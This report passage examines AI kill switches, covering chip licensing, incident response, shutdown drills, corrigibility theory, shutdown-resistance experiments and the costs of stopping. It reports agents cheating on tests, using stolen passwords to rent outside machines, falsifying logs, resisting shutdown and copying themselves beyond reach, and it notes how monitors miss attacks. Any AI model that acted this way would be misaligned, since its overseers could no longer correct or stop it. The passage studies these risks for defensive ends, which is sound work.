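No complete version of this system is in general use on AI chips. CNAS found that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia already had many of the necessary features. iPhones use them to block unauthorised apps, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has tampered with the chips in its data centres. But companies don't usually design these features to withstand a wealthy attacker who has physical access to the chip. CNAS estimated in January 2024 that leading firms would need 18 months to four years of technical work to close the gap. Almost two years later, Petrie's stronger version was still a design for future chips. Older chips without the circuits would keep working, though a software update could give some of them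 a weaker form of licence.

Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposes the idea. Its *No Backdoors No Kill Switches No Spyware* argues that built-in kill switches "create single points of failure" that attackers could exploit. Petrie's own analysis supports part of this objection. An attacker could issue unlimited licences by stealing the signing keys, or permanently disable the chips by destroying every copy of the keys. Petrie would store backups in several places and require several parties to sign each licence. These precautions would make an attack harder, but many unrelated users would still depend on the same keys.

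### Automatic shutdown

Fail-safe designs can also stop AI agents without a person deciding to. At OpenAI, staff still make that decision, but the company is working towards graded responses to different kinds of misbehaviour. It eventually aims to have "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", in which the monitoring system would stop the agents itself.

The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, one of which is dangerous, and its monitor catches 99% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The monitor would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one. The company could probably tolerate automatically stopping 100 harmless sessions a day, but not stopping all its research 100 times a day. A monitor that can shut down everything therefore has to be far more accurate than one that can stop only a single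 session.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic shutdown mainly for accidents, such as many agents interacting faster than people can follow. The shutdown would act at once and be easy to reset, like the circuit breakers that halt trading when a stock market falls too quickly. If an AI system is deliberately working against its operators, the paper instead recommends a planned series of stronger measures, which people authorise and keep in place until they have checked that the danger is over.

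In the first few minutes, though, staff may not know which kind of incident they have. In July, OpenAI's agents started by cheating on a test and ended up coordinating an attack on another company. So it makes sense to halt the suspicious agents automatically and let people decide on any broader shutdown.

### From alarm to verified stop

An emergency shutdown requires much more than pressing the switch. Suppose a company leaves 200 agents working overnight to make its training program faster. At 1:00, one agent finds a password in an old file and shares it with others. Twelve of them use it without permission to rent machines from an outside cloud company, because they have run out of chips for their experiments.

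**Detection.** At 1:25, a monitor that reads the agents' reasoning alerts the engineer on call. This can only happen if the monitor covers the agents' work. OpenAI's monitors weren't running on the evaluations behind its July incident. The alert that led to an investigation came on 19 July, eight days after agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. People can also fail to pass on a warning. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams noticed agents using the message board and the internet, but the people who led the response in early July didn't know how significant this was.

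**Location.** The engineer now has to find out which agents are involved, which machines they are using and what they can log in to. The monitor flagged twelve agents, but any of the 200 might have seen the password. If the company has no complete list of its agents and their accounts, the engineer may stop too few.

**Authority.** At 1:40, the engineer still can't tell whether someone approved the rented machines. If only a senior manager can stop the project, the agents keep running until that person wakes up. OpenAI's revised plan sets out who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Such rules were far from universal in 2025. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds in the industry for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

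At 1:55, the engineer halts all 200 agents because the password may have spread. The model stops answering within a minute. But a kill switch that acts only on the model doesn't stop the programs that the agents started on the rented machines, which are ordinary software and run without the model. The engineer also has to cancel the password and get the cloud company to switch off the machines.

**Confirmation.** By 3:00, the cloud company has confirmed that the machines are off, and the engineer has checked that the password no longer works. The engineer also searches for other accounts, copied files and programs set to start later. These checks should use records that the agents couldn't have changed. Colgan and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent sends its operator false logs, so the operator's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

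The company still shouldn't restart the agents in the morning. Gruetzemacher separates containment, which stops an incident, from "threat neutralization", which removes its cause. If a company lifts containment before removing the cause, the same incident could happen again. Here, the company would have to remove other exposed passwords and find out why the agents acted as if they could rent machines.

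### How could a company test its switch?

Oil refineries and chemical plants have had emergency shutdown systems for decades. In a typical system, a sensor measures pressure and a controller closes a valve if the pressure is too high. Engineers specify such a system by its probability of failing when needed. Under the international standard IEC 61508, a system at the lowest of four safety levels may fail between one time in 10 and one time in 100, and a system at the highest level between one time in 10,000 and one time in 100,000.

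Regular testing is part of the calculation, because a valve can rust in place without anyone noticing. For a simple system, the average probability of failure is roughly:

probability of failure when needed = λ × T / 2

λ is how often a hidden fault develops, and T is the time between full tests. If a hidden fault develops once in 50 years on average and the plant tests the system every year, the probability is 0.02 × 1 / 2, or 1%. Testing every three months reduces it to 0.25% with the same equipment.

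An equivalent target for an AI company might be to stop at least 99% of incidents of a certain kind within an hour and confirm that they have stopped. The company could test this with unannounced drills. A separate team would give some agents secret instructions to act outside their task in a harmless way, then measure the time from the first forbidden action to a confirmed stop. About 300 drills in a row without a failure would support a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. Twenty-nine would be enough to support a rate of at least 90% with the same confidence.

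A company could run hundreds of drills to test its monitor and its stop command. It couldn't wake its engineers or call its cloud suppliers that often, so it would have less evidence about those steps, which matter just as much. If detection, location, authority, action and confirmation each work 95% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, the whole response works only 77% of the time.

Published tests of detection suggest that AI companies are far from meeting industrial standards. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 specially designed simulated attacks, running each ten times. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten runs and caught only eight every time. The attacks weren't a random sample of what agents do, so Anthropic wouldn't necessarily miss half of all real incidents. The test also dates from Claude Opus 4.6, and the company may have improved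 its monitoring since. The test is still useful because it gave the company a failure rate it can try to reduce.

A good result would mean less for an AI company than for a refinery. A valve changes little from year to year, while a company may replace its model every few months, and each new model would need new tests. The industrial calculation also assumes that parts fail by chance. Colgan and colleagues point out that a capable AI system might deceive its operators, falsify the monitoring and attack the system that carries the stop command, all at once. The 77% figure would then be too optimistic. Drills with an agent that lets itself be stopped also can't show whether a more capable system would do the same.

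### Copies and published weights

A model that runs in many data centres may still be easy to stop if one company controls them all, because the company can send the same command to every site. Stopping the model is much harder when its copies have different owners.

Colgan and colleagues imagine a medium-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented space in a data centre. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and creates new accounts for itself. The original developer can't stop the agent because the licence gives the developer no control over the adapted version. The data centre can switch off the machines, but only after someone works out that the agent is running there.

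Finding these machines may be difficult. Running a model takes far less compute than training it, so many more sites can run a dangerous system than could have created it, and those sites are smaller and less visible. In a RAND exercise, participants playing senior US security officials responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that a key need was to work out who or what was behind the attack.

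Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can download a model and run it. A developer that later finds a dangerous fault can take down its own copy but can't recall the others. Users can also change the model without telling anyone, and Somani and colleagues note that this makes warning signs harder to detect. Thieves who stole a private model's weights would create a similar problem.

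Some incidents can still be stopped after a model's weights are published. If one person's agent attacks a bank from a rented server, the hosting company can switch off that server, no matter who developed the model. The other copies matter if they are likely to cause the same harm, or if the agent can move. Colgan and colleagues accept that a shutdown probably won't work against an agent that can set itself up elsewhere faster than people can find it. Gruetzemacher adds that a system might leave inactive copies on other devices that could restart after the emergency measures end.

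### Local and global shutdown

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, thinks a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", because "you literally unplug a cable", but that a global one would be "an almost impossible thing to do". He told Hall that local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far. OpenAI stopped the July attack with ordinary measures on its own systems, which supports his view.

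*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do quickly and alone about an AI system that had spread around the world and threatened humanity. One option is to shut down the internet, which has no central switch. The government could try to make the largest network companies stop directing traffic, but most of them are probably outside the United States, and the government would need to control nearly all of them at once.

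It might be easier to attack the system that turns website names into numerical addresses. That system depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations, nine of which are based in the United States. Other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after an attack. An AI system could also store the numerical addresses itself and avoid using names.

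Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain.

Vermeer also considers nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulses would damage electronics on the ground. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 explosions. The walls of a data centre might protect the equipment inside, while the damage to power grids could be enormous, and other countries might think they were under nuclear attack. A third idea is to release specialised AI programs that hunt down the rogue system or compete with it for computing power. These would do less damage if they worked,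 but nobody knows whether they would, and people might lose control of them too.

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, so governments should plan together before a crisis and concentrate on preventing one. Even a successful internet shutdown would only contain the system. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and organise the search without the internet.

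## Would a capable AI system accept being shut down?

Today's AI systems usually stop when someone tells them to, but nobody knows how to guarantee that a more capable system would. Almost any goal would give a system a practical reason to resist shutdown, even if it had no fear of death, because it can't reach the goal once it is off.

### Why a chess robot might protect itself

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would show certain tendencies, including self-protection, unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play chess. Being turned off would be a terrible outcome by the robot's own standards, because it would play no more games.

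Suppose a robot is built only to win games. It would win 100 more if left running, but there is a 50% chance that someone will switch it off tonight before it plays any of them, so on average it would win 50. Tampering with the switch would take time in which it could have won five games, but would cut the chance of shutdown to 10%. It would then win 85.5 games on average (90% of 95). The robot will therefore tamper with the switch, even though nobody programmed it to value its own survival.

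This reasoning applies only to systems that can plan around a switch. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that it is easy to make a simple program stop at the press of a button. This becomes harder when a system is capable enough to consider disabling the button, talking people out of pressing it, or building another system without one.

The argument also has mathematical versions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes one in which a system that shuts down stays in that state forever, while a system that keeps running can still reach many others. Under most ways of assigning rewards to these states, some other state is better than being off. For example, if a system could end up in any of ten states, one of which is shutdown, and the rewards were random, shutdown would be best only one time in ten.

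Companies don't choose their AI systems' goals at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, criticises a related theorem for assuming that training gives no evidence of how a system will behave in new situations. In practice, models apply much of what they learn to similar cases, so a model that has learned to respect requests to stop may respect unfamiliar ones too. A system can also have several goals, and respect for people's wishes may outweigh its reasons to continue. Similarly, Thorstad's dog wants to eat the things it picks up on walks but drops them when told to.

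This is a good objection to Thorstad's main target, the claim that capable systems will resist shutdown in a catastrophe. It is less reassuring about smaller incidents, because an agent that puts slightly too much weight on finishing its job could keep running for a few more minutes, which may be long enough to do serious damage.

### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call a system "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it. A corrigible system would let people change it or turn it off, and wouldn't deceive or manipulate them. It would repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and would make sure any system it built could also be shut down. This last requirement is especially important for automated research, in which agents help build their own successors.

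Rewarding a system for shutting down when someone presses a button could make it accept shutdown, but the size of the reward is hard to get right. Suppose an agent expects 100 points from finishing its work. If shutdown is worth 40 points, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutdown is worth 150, the agent gains by getting people to press it, perhaps by doing something alarming. Both incentives disappear only if shutdown is worth exactly 100.

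This balance, which researchers call "utility indifference", is difficult to maintain because the value of carrying on changes as the work proceeds. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a simple version that calculates the reward only once the system has reached the stage where someone can press the button. The system may still gain by avoiding that stage. An indifferent agent also has no reason to look after its switch, so it would leave a broken one unrepaired if fixing it reduced its reward by even one point. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all their requirements.

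*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes the opposite, a system whose final goal is to be shut down. If it escaped human control and reached its off button, it would press the button instead of harming anyone. The main objection is that a system that couldn't reach the button might threaten people until they pressed it, but the paper argues that this problem isn't so serious.

### The off-switch game

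Another approach gives the system a reason to seek a person's judgement. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that tries to do what is good for a person but isn't sure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the person decide whether to switch it off. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a version in which the action's value is first drawn at random and only the person learns it.

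Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The robot's options are worth:

- **Acting at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- **Switching itself off:** 0
- **Letting a perfectly informed person decide:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The person adds four points by blocking the action when it would do harm. This robot is switched off only when carrying on would have been worse, so being switched off isn't a failure for it.

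Real people make mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly with probability e, they sometimes block a good action and sometimes allow a bad one. Deferring is then worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

This is more than 2 only while e is below 0.4, so the robot should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot would be acting alone. If the robot were 95% sure that its action was good, the person would have to be wrong less than 5% of the time.

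A robot that is completely sure of its goal therefore gains nothing by deferring to a person, and loses something if the person ever makes a mistake. Sometimes we don't want a robot to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off. But a robot that was wrongly certain of its goal wouldn't let its operators switch it off either.

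Making the robot less certain doesn't fully solve this. Soares and colleagues describe a system whose goal is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better but still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt about its goal. Too much uncertainty also makes a robot less useful. If the robot had other ways to learn what people want, it might disable the switch first and use them afterwards.

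The game also assumes the robot is already trying to do what is good for the person. No company can yet guarantee this, so the result is better understood as a design target than a prediction about today's models.

### Learning from interruptions

People can accidentally teach a system to avoid shutdown by interrupting it while it learns. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 1 point for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to switch the robot off and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore average 0.5 points, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its owners still want the boxes. A more capable robot might learn to disable the switch instead.

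Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if nobody will ever interrupt it again. Whether it does depends on how it estimates the value of an action. Two standard methods add the immediate reward, r, to the value of what comes next, which γ reduces slightly because it lies in the future:

- **Q-learning:** r + γ × (value of the best next action)
- **Sarsa:** r + γ × (value of the next action the robot actually takes)

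When someone interrupts the robot, its next action is to stop. Sarsa learns from that action and lowers its estimate of the value of going outside, while Q-learning still uses the best action the robot could have taken. Orseau and Armstrong proved that, under certain conditions, interruptions leave no lasting bias in Q-learning, and that a small change gives Sarsa the same property.

They left open whether this would work for methods that adjust a system's behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Companies commonly use such methods to train language models. A language model has also read about shutdown, so it could work out a reason to avoid it without having experienced it. A robot that never expects an interruption also won't prepare for one, for example by putting down a heavy box before a shutdown planned for 2 a.m.

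### Agents that don't mind how long they run

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. For any given running time, the agent would still prefer good work to bad. But it would never accept worse work to change its chances of running longer.

One of the project's test questions shows the difference. A model has to write a speech for a mayor and can spend some of its effort making a later shutdown more likely.

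| Choice | Score if shut down early | Score if shut down late | Chance of late shutdown | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the shutdown time alone | 4 | 9 | 40% | 6.0 |
| Try to delay shutdown | 3 | 8 | 70% | 6.5 |

An agent that maximises its average score will try to delay shutdown, but one that is indifferent to running time won't, because delaying makes the speech worse no matter when shutdown comes.

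Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained models this way in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, with a reward that shrinks each time an agent chooses the same running time again. On questions like the one above, the average probability that a small Qwen model would try to influence its shutdown fell from 62% to 30%, and for a small Llama model it fell from 42% to 23%. Trying to influence its shutdown was the Qwen model's most likely answer to 59% of the questions before training and about 1% afterwards.

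The models had trained only on choices with guaranteed outcomes, so it is encouraging that the effect carried over to questions involving chance. But they were small models answering multiple-choice questions about imaginary shutdowns, and 23% is far too high to rely on in an emergency. The experiments can't show whether a highly capable agent would stay indifferent during real work.

Thorstad mainly complains that indifference makes agents less useful. One training question offers a policy memo worth 7 points in the default time or 10 with more time. An indifferent agent would choose each about equally often and average 8.5, while an ordinary agent would take the extra time and score 10. The loss grows with the value of the extra time. Thornley argues that such agents can still be useful, but the team has not yet tested whether they are useful in the ordinary sense. A company could avoid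 some of the loss by setting the running time itself.

### A drive to survive, or unclear instructions?

In tests, some leading AI models have interfered with their own shutdown or kept working after being asked to stop. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of seven recent models complied in every scenario, though most refused only rarely.

Researchers disagree about what such behaviour means. Thorstad reports that when a Google DeepMind team repeated one well-known experiment with clearer shutdown instructions, three leading models stopped resisting. They also stopped resisting when the team said it would wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A drive to survive should have made them resist more in that case, so this is good evidence that the original instructions were confusing.

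But confusion can't explain every case. Biyani and colleagues found that some models kept working even after confirming that a request was genuine, and some of these models' replies mentioned unfinished work. This fits Omohundro's argument, in which staying on is only a means to an end, but it also fits the simpler explanation that companies train agents heavily to finish tasks. The reasons a model gives can't show which explanation is right, because they may not be the real causes of its behaviour.

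### Designing a switch for an agent that might not cooperate

An agent that ignores a stop message because it misunderstood can do as much damage as one that ignores it on purpose, so an emergency switch shouldn't depend on the agent's cooperation. It should act on something the agent can't control, such as the servers that run the model or the accounts it uses. The agent should also have no permission to change the switch or the monitoring it relies on.

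Attackers can also fake stop messages. Biyani and colleagues found that when models couldn't check where a request came from, those that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were also the easiest to stop with fake ones.

A request is still useful for routine shutdowns, since it lets the agent save its work and leave other systems in good order. A company could cut the agent off a minute after sending the request, whatever the agent replied. If staff suspect an attack, they should skip the request, because a warning would give the agent time to act.

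Training agents to accept shutdown is still worthwhile, because an outside switch works only on machines that someone can find and control. An agent with no reason to avoid shutdown is less likely to copy itself to machines the switch can't reach. But a company should test the switch as if that training had failed. In a drill, it could tell a harmless agent to ignore every stop message, then check whether the switch still ended the agent's work on time.

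## What does stopping AI systems cost, and when is it worth it?

Stopping an AI system can be worthwhile even if the alarm is probably false, because a short stop may do far less harm than it prevents. How much harm it does depends mostly on how much is shut down. A company that halts one unreleased model can use its chips for other work, but shutting down systems that customers rely on may interrupt hospitals and businesses that had nothing to do with the danger.

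### What OpenAI's restrictions cost

OpenAI has published the most detail about stopping its own systems. On 20 July 2026, it shut down the service that ran its training environments after finding that agents had broken into its research systems. It restored the service with strict limits and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Engineers checked the halted work piece by piece to decide what could safely restart. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer products continued.

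In August, OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it didn't quantify them. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold four weeks after the shutdown.

On 7 August, OpenAI restricted Astra, then unreleased, to more secure environments because early evidence suggested it might be capable of extremely serious cyberattacks. OpenAI later reported that, in the reinforcement learning work it analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after the restriction. The amount allocated to other classes rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

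A 17.2% rise in the other models' computing power can offset most of a 59.2% fall in Astra's because the other models were using about three times as much before. If Astra had 100 chips and the others had 293, Astra would have lost 59 and the others would have gained 50, so the total would have fallen from 393 chips to 384, or about 2%.

OpenAI says researchers switched to other models, and some staff described finding new uses for the chips. This explanation is plausible, but the figures cover only one week, and use of the other models may partly have been recovering from the July pause.

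The restriction limited one model effectively, more than halving the computing power that Astra used, but it would have been a poor way to slow OpenAI's research as a whole. That would require a limit on total computing power, or at least a rule covering every model that could take over the work.

Research may still have slowed by more than 2%. Staff spent time moving their work, and if researchers learn mainly from experiments on the newest models, experiments on older ones are a poor replacement. But the restriction didn't delay Astra's release for long. OpenAI had released it by 4 September, when Fortune (2026) compared its test scores with those of other public models.

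A company can also use the chips for other work during a stop. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing power for Astra's reinforcement learning went to runs that tested the new security measures. A company could decide in advance to use chips freed by an emergency stop for safety work.

Anthropic stopped less, pausing only its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, along with some tests of unreleased models, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Better security also took staff time. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

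Both companies decided what to pause after something had gone wrong. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs predictable slowdowns that outsiders can verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Stock exchanges and nuclear power stations have used predictable stops for decades.

### Trading halts

US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close. A 13% fall stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. In March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the index reached the 7% trigger four times in eight trading days. Each halt covered more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes after the halt ended.

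The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and trading firms, concluded that these halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm. The exchanges and firms were partly judging their own rules, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without the halts. But there is strong evidence that the exchanges could stop and restart the market on schedule.

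They could do this because the exchanges had agreed beforehand when to stop, for how long, and how to reopen, and the industry runs tests four times a year. The one important manual step was slower. The futures exchange CME waited to hear about each halt on a conference call and stopped trading about a minute late. Traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in those gaps.

The exchanges took more than twenty years to arrive at the 7% trigger. In 1988, after the previous year's crash, they set the trigger at a 250-point fall in the Dow Jones index, then about 12%. The index rose so much that by October 1997 even a higher trigger of 350 points was a fall of only 4.5%. That trigger halted trading that month, and a further fall closed the market early on a day when regulators thought it should have stayed open. The exchanges then switched to percentages and raised the first trigger to 10%. In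 May 2010, the Dow fell about 9% and recovered within minutes without setting off a halt, so they lowered the first trigger to 7%.

AI companies should expect to revise their triggers too, probably more often, because they replace their models so frequently.

### Reactor shutdowns

A nuclear reactor can also stop automatically, but its operators can stop it too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending* defines a "scram" as a sudden shutdown, usually by rapidly inserting control rods. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, which compiles the regulator's data, counts 779 scrams at American reactors from January 2011 to November 2026, of which automatic systems started 464 and operators started 315.

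Over the last five years, nuclear reactors took about 11 days on average to return to 95% power after a scram (an emergency shutdown). But there were only about 41 scrams a year across roughly 95 reactors, so the average reactor had one every two or three years and lost little more than 1% of its running time. Operators have started two-fifths of all scrams, which suggests that people will use a disruptive stop if they clearly have the authority and know how to restart afterwards.

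Electricity customers rarely notice when a nuclear reactor shuts down in an emergency, because other power stations replace the lost power. Users of an AI model are similarly protected only if they can switch to another model or do the work themselves.

Reactors and markets also have shutdown triggers that can be measured directly, which AI companies mostly lack. An exchange can measure exactly how far an index has fallen, but an AI company usually has to infer whether an agent is dangerous from its reasoning and actions. Some AI triggers could be nearly as clear, such as an agent connecting to a machine that isn't on an approved list. OpenAI already reserves its highest-priority alert for likely violations of a critical security boundary.

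### 45 minutes at Knight Capital

The American broker Knight Capital had no such trigger when its trading software failed on 1 August 2012. Knight handled about a tenth of trading in American shares, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. The SEC's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), describes how a technician installed new code on seven servers but missed the eighth. The old code on that server didn't detect when a customer's order was complete, so it kept trading. In 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 orders, and lost more than $460 million.

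Senior staff saw the unwanted shares accumulating as soon as the market opened. Many of the trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected this limit to anything that could stop the orders. The firm also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its engineers tried to find the fault while the software was still trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused them to make the same mistake as the eighth.

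If the losses built up at a steady rate, disconnecting after five minutes would have saved Knight about $400 million. The business it lost that morning would almost certainly have cost it far less. AI companies can learn from this to stop a system before trying to work out what is wrong with it. The engineers on duty need permission to do so.

Knight also had warnings. Before the market opened, its computers had sent staff 97 emails about the error. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. An AI company that logs suspicious behaviour without assigning anyone to respond could fail in the same way.

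### A rule for deciding

Disconnecting Knight's software would have been an easy decision in hindsight. During an incident, staff have to compare a certain cost with a harm that may never happen. A simple rule is to stop if:

p × H × s > C

Here p is the probability that the danger is real, H is the harm it would do if nobody stopped it, s is the share of that harm the stop would prevent, and C is the cost of stopping. Dividing C by H × s gives the lowest p at which stopping is worthwhile.

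The following numbers are invented. Suppose a shutdown would cost $1 billion, the danger, if real, would cause $100 billion in harm, and the shutdown would prevent half of that harm. The company should stop if it thinks the chance that the danger is real is more than 1 / (100 × 0.5), or 2%.

An alarm can easily raise the probability above 2% and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose a real emergency happens on one day in 1,000. The alarm goes off in 95% of emergencies, but also on 1% of ordinary days. Over 10,000 days, the company could expect:

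| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days with an emergency | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Ordinary days | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |
| All days | 109.4 | 9,890.6 | 10,000 |

Only 9.5 of the 109.4 alarms are real, so an alarm means about a 9% chance of danger. That is well above the 2% threshold, so the company should stop its AI systems every time. The 109 stops would cost about $109 billion over 27 years and prevent $475 billion of harm, although about nine in ten of them would be needless.

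The result depends heavily on the inputs. The threshold would rise to 20% if the harm were $10 billion instead of $100 billion, if the stop cost ten times as much, or if it prevented 5% of the harm instead of 50%. In any of these cases, the company shouldn't stop on the alarm alone. A stop might prevent that little harm if it missed most of the machines involved, or if backup power kept a data centre running after someone cut its grid connection.

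Nobody knows the right values for a frontier model. Someone who thinks an escaped system could kill millions of people would set H so high that almost any alarm would justify a stop, while someone who expects a stolen database at worst would rarely stop anything. The rule can't settle that disagreement, but it makes clear that they disagree about H. Under the rule, the fact that an alarm is probably false is also not, by itself, a good reason to keep the system running.

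### Why people might not press the switch

Even if the rule is right, people may find it hard to follow. In the example, the alarm goes off about four times a year, and there is a 40% chance that the first ten stops are all needless. Those stops would then have cost $10 billion over two and a half years without preventing anything. The staff could easily start ignoring the alarm, or their managers could make it less sensitive.

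Companies also don't pay for all the harm they might cause. Suppose the company would bear the whole $1 billion cost of stopping but only $10 billion of the $100 billion harm, and other people would bear the rest. For the company, the threshold is 20% instead of 2%. It would save money by ignoring an alarm with a 9% chance of being real, though society as a whole would be better off if it stopped.

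Michael Vermeer of RAND made a point similar to Hall's, saying that "the incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch". Competition makes this worse. When Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training, both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nolan notes that slowing down too much could lose them customers.

A trigger agreed in advance removes some of this pressure, because the engineer on duty doesn't have to justify each stop to a manager who is thinking about a product launch. The trigger works only if managers accept that most stops will turn out to be unnecessary. They should judge the engineer by what the alarm showed at the time, not by what an investigation found later.

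A trigger doesn't help with dangers nobody anticipated. In those cases, someone has to decide whether to stop the system, possibly before they have all the information, as Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley pointed out to Hall. Making the company liable for harm to others would bring its own threshold closer to 2%. So would making stops cheaper, for example by regularly saving an agent's work so the agent can resume where it stopped.

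### People who depend on the model

People who don't pay the cost of a shutdown may also order one too readily. The $1 billion in the example covers only the company's own losses. If a shutdown also cost its customers $4 billion, the full cost would be $5 billion and the threshold would be 10%, so an alarm with a 9% chance of being real would no longer justify a shutdown.

Customers have already lost access to models for reasons that had nothing to do with them. The June 2026 export-control order against two of Anthropic's models cut off American customers too. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) calls it the first use of export controls against a live AI model. Those customers could probably go back to older models, so shutting down all of a company's models would be much more disruptive.

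The harm from a shutdown also depends on how long it lasts. Suppose a hospital uses a model to pick out the most urgent X-rays. If the model stops for an hour, doctors can read the images in the order they arrive, but if it stops for two weeks and the hospital has reassigned the staff who used to do the sorting, some patients will wait too long. The harm would be worse if every nearby hospital used the same model, because none could take the others' patients.

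Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that some health technology leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, now design an AI tool's kill switch before launching the tool. A hospital that can safely turn off its own tool is also better prepared for a developer to turn it off, as long as staff know how to work without it.

McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, similarly warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan. The consultancy Gartner recommends designing systems so that business processes don't collapse if an AI supplier has to go offline. Gartner sells this kind of advice, but it is sensible because an ordinary technical failure could also cut customers off. Keeping a second supplier or trained staff in reserve costs money every year, so many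 firms may not do it until they have lost access once.

A shutdown could also disable systems that protect against dangerous AI. OpenAI expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. If the same model ran both the suspicious agents and the systems monitoring them, halting it everywhere would make it harder for the company to find out what the agents had done. OpenAI's restrictions also interrupted safety research, which the company prioritized when it moved projects to the more secure environments.

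### Starting with a narrow stop

These costs are a good reason to start with the smallest stop that might work. Suppose the company in the example could halt only the suspicious agents and block their accounts, at a cost of $10 million, and this would prevent 40% of the harm. The threshold would be 0.025%, or one chance in 4,000. Staff could do this at every alarm without worrying much about being wrong.

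The narrow stop also weakens the case for a full shutdown. If a full shutdown prevents 50% of the harm and the narrow stop has already prevented 40%, going further adds only 10 percentage points. That would save $10 billion if the danger were real and cost about $1 billion, so the full shutdown is now worthwhile only if the probability of real danger is above about 10%. With the alarm alone, that probability is 9%, which no longer justifies a full shutdown.

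Staff can use the time to investigate. Suppose their review rules out nine in ten false alarms and never dismisses a real one. An alarm that remains after review then has a 49% chance of being real, up from 9% before, which easily justifies the full shutdown. The company would shut everything down about 20 times in 10,000 days instead of 109. Reviewing first would be riskier if the suspicious agents were still running.

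A narrow stop may miss part of the problem. If the agents had already copied themselves elsewhere, halting the known ones might prevent only 5% of the harm. A full shutdown would then prevent another 45 percentage points of it, its threshold would fall to about 2%, and the company should order it without waiting for the review. After a narrow stop, staff therefore need to check within minutes whether suspicious activity is continuing, and they need permission to shut down more if it is.

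## Who may order a shutdown under existing laws and proposals?

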